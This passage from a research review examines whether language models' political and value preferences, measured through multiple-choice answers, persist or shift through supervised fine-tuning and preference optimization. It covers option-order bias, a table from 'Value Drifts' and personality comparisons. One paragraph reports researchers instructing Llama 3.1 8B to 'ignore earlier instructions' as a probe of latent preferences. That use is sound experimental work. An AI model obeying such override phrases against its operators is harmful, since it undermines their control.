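Before any tuning, Qwen3-8B-Base chose the first option on 94.9% to 100% of questions, depending on the question set, and the other two models did so on at least 98.7%. Liu and colleagues say these answers can't be read as value preferences, because the models had not learned the answer format. The pattern is a response bias towards either the first position or the digit 1, since the first option was always labelled 1.

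A habit of always choosing the first option could still look like a political leaning. Suppose the first option is the Democrats' majority answer on 40 questions, the Republicans' on 20 and neither group's on another 40. A model with this habit would agree with one of the two groups on 60 questions, and on 40 of those, or 67%, it would agree with Democrats.

The researchers then tuned the models on different mixtures of the two groups' answers. On questions the training had covered, the models' answers were more lopsided than the data. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture could remove the leaning, but direct preference optimization often required a clear majority of opposing answers.

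An earlier preference could also affect a model's behavior without showing in its final score. The researchers told versions of Llama 3.1 8B to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other group's answer. Among models that were neutral after two stages, those that had also been neutral after the first stage switched on 58% of the relevant questions, while those that had shown a clear preference after the first stage switched on only 5% to 7%.

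These preferences probably do not all concern values. In most cases, reversing the order of the options reversed how the models' leaning changed with the training mixture. Memorising answer numbers would produce this result because the two groups' majority answers lie on opposite sides of the scale, so a model that has learned to answer "2" moves to the other side when the order is reversed. The base models' preference for the first option and the tuned models' preference for a political group may both depend partly on how the researchers numbered the answers.

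### Whether the findings conflict

Bhatia and colleagues compare a model before and after tuning, while Christian and colleagues compare models from different families after the same training. Suppose two base models support a policy in 20% and 40% of their answers, and the same tuning raises these figures to 70% and 80%. Tuning has moved each model by at least 40 points, but half of the original gap between them remains.

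The figures in *Value Drifts* suggest such a gap. The table averages the changes over all 11 topics for two models that were trained first on WildChat and then on the same artificial preference data.

| Direct preference optimization towards | Llama 3 3B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Support | +42 points | +44 points |
| Opposition | +49 points | +23 points |

The two models moved about equally far towards support, but Qwen moved less than half as far as Llama towards opposition, and less on every topic. A general difference in how easily the models learn would have affected both directions. The result suggests that even stated opinions depend partly on the base model, though it comes from single runs, and Bhatia and colleagues did not set out to study what pretraining contributes.

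Later training also puts more pressure on some preferences than on others. A preference can survive because the training hardly concerns it. Ordinary preference data seldom compares two political opinions, and it may seldom compare freedom with love. Persistence is good evidence of a stable disposition only if later training pushed against the preference. Training put some pressure on the difference between the two families of reward models, since it moved them closer together, but nobody trained them on pairs designed to reverse that difference. Persona vectors that still steer tuned models do not settle whether a disposition is stable either, because a model can keep a representation without using it by default.

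### How far words and values can stand in for traits

Communion is related to agreeableness, and agency to the assertive side of extraversion. But choosing "love" as the greatest thing expresses a view about what is worth having, while agreeableness describes how someone treats other people. A rude character in a novel could also choose "love". A reward model scores answers rather than writing them, so its scores show which words it rates highly, and only the log-probabilities indicate what a model would write.

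Opinions and stereotypes are further from personality. Support for climate action is a position on one issue, and the stereotype that Italians are lazy is about other people. Opinions and stereotypes are useful mainly as examples of how a tendency can persist through training or change with it.

None of these studies measured the Big Five in the same models. The nearest comparison comes from TRAIT, the test built from everyday situations, where the base version of Llama 3 8B chose agreeable answers more often than Gemma 2B did. Gemma's preference for communion words would suggest the opposite. However, TRAIT tested different versions of Gemma and Llama from those in the reward-model study, and the larger Llama may have scored higher because it was better at recognising good advice.
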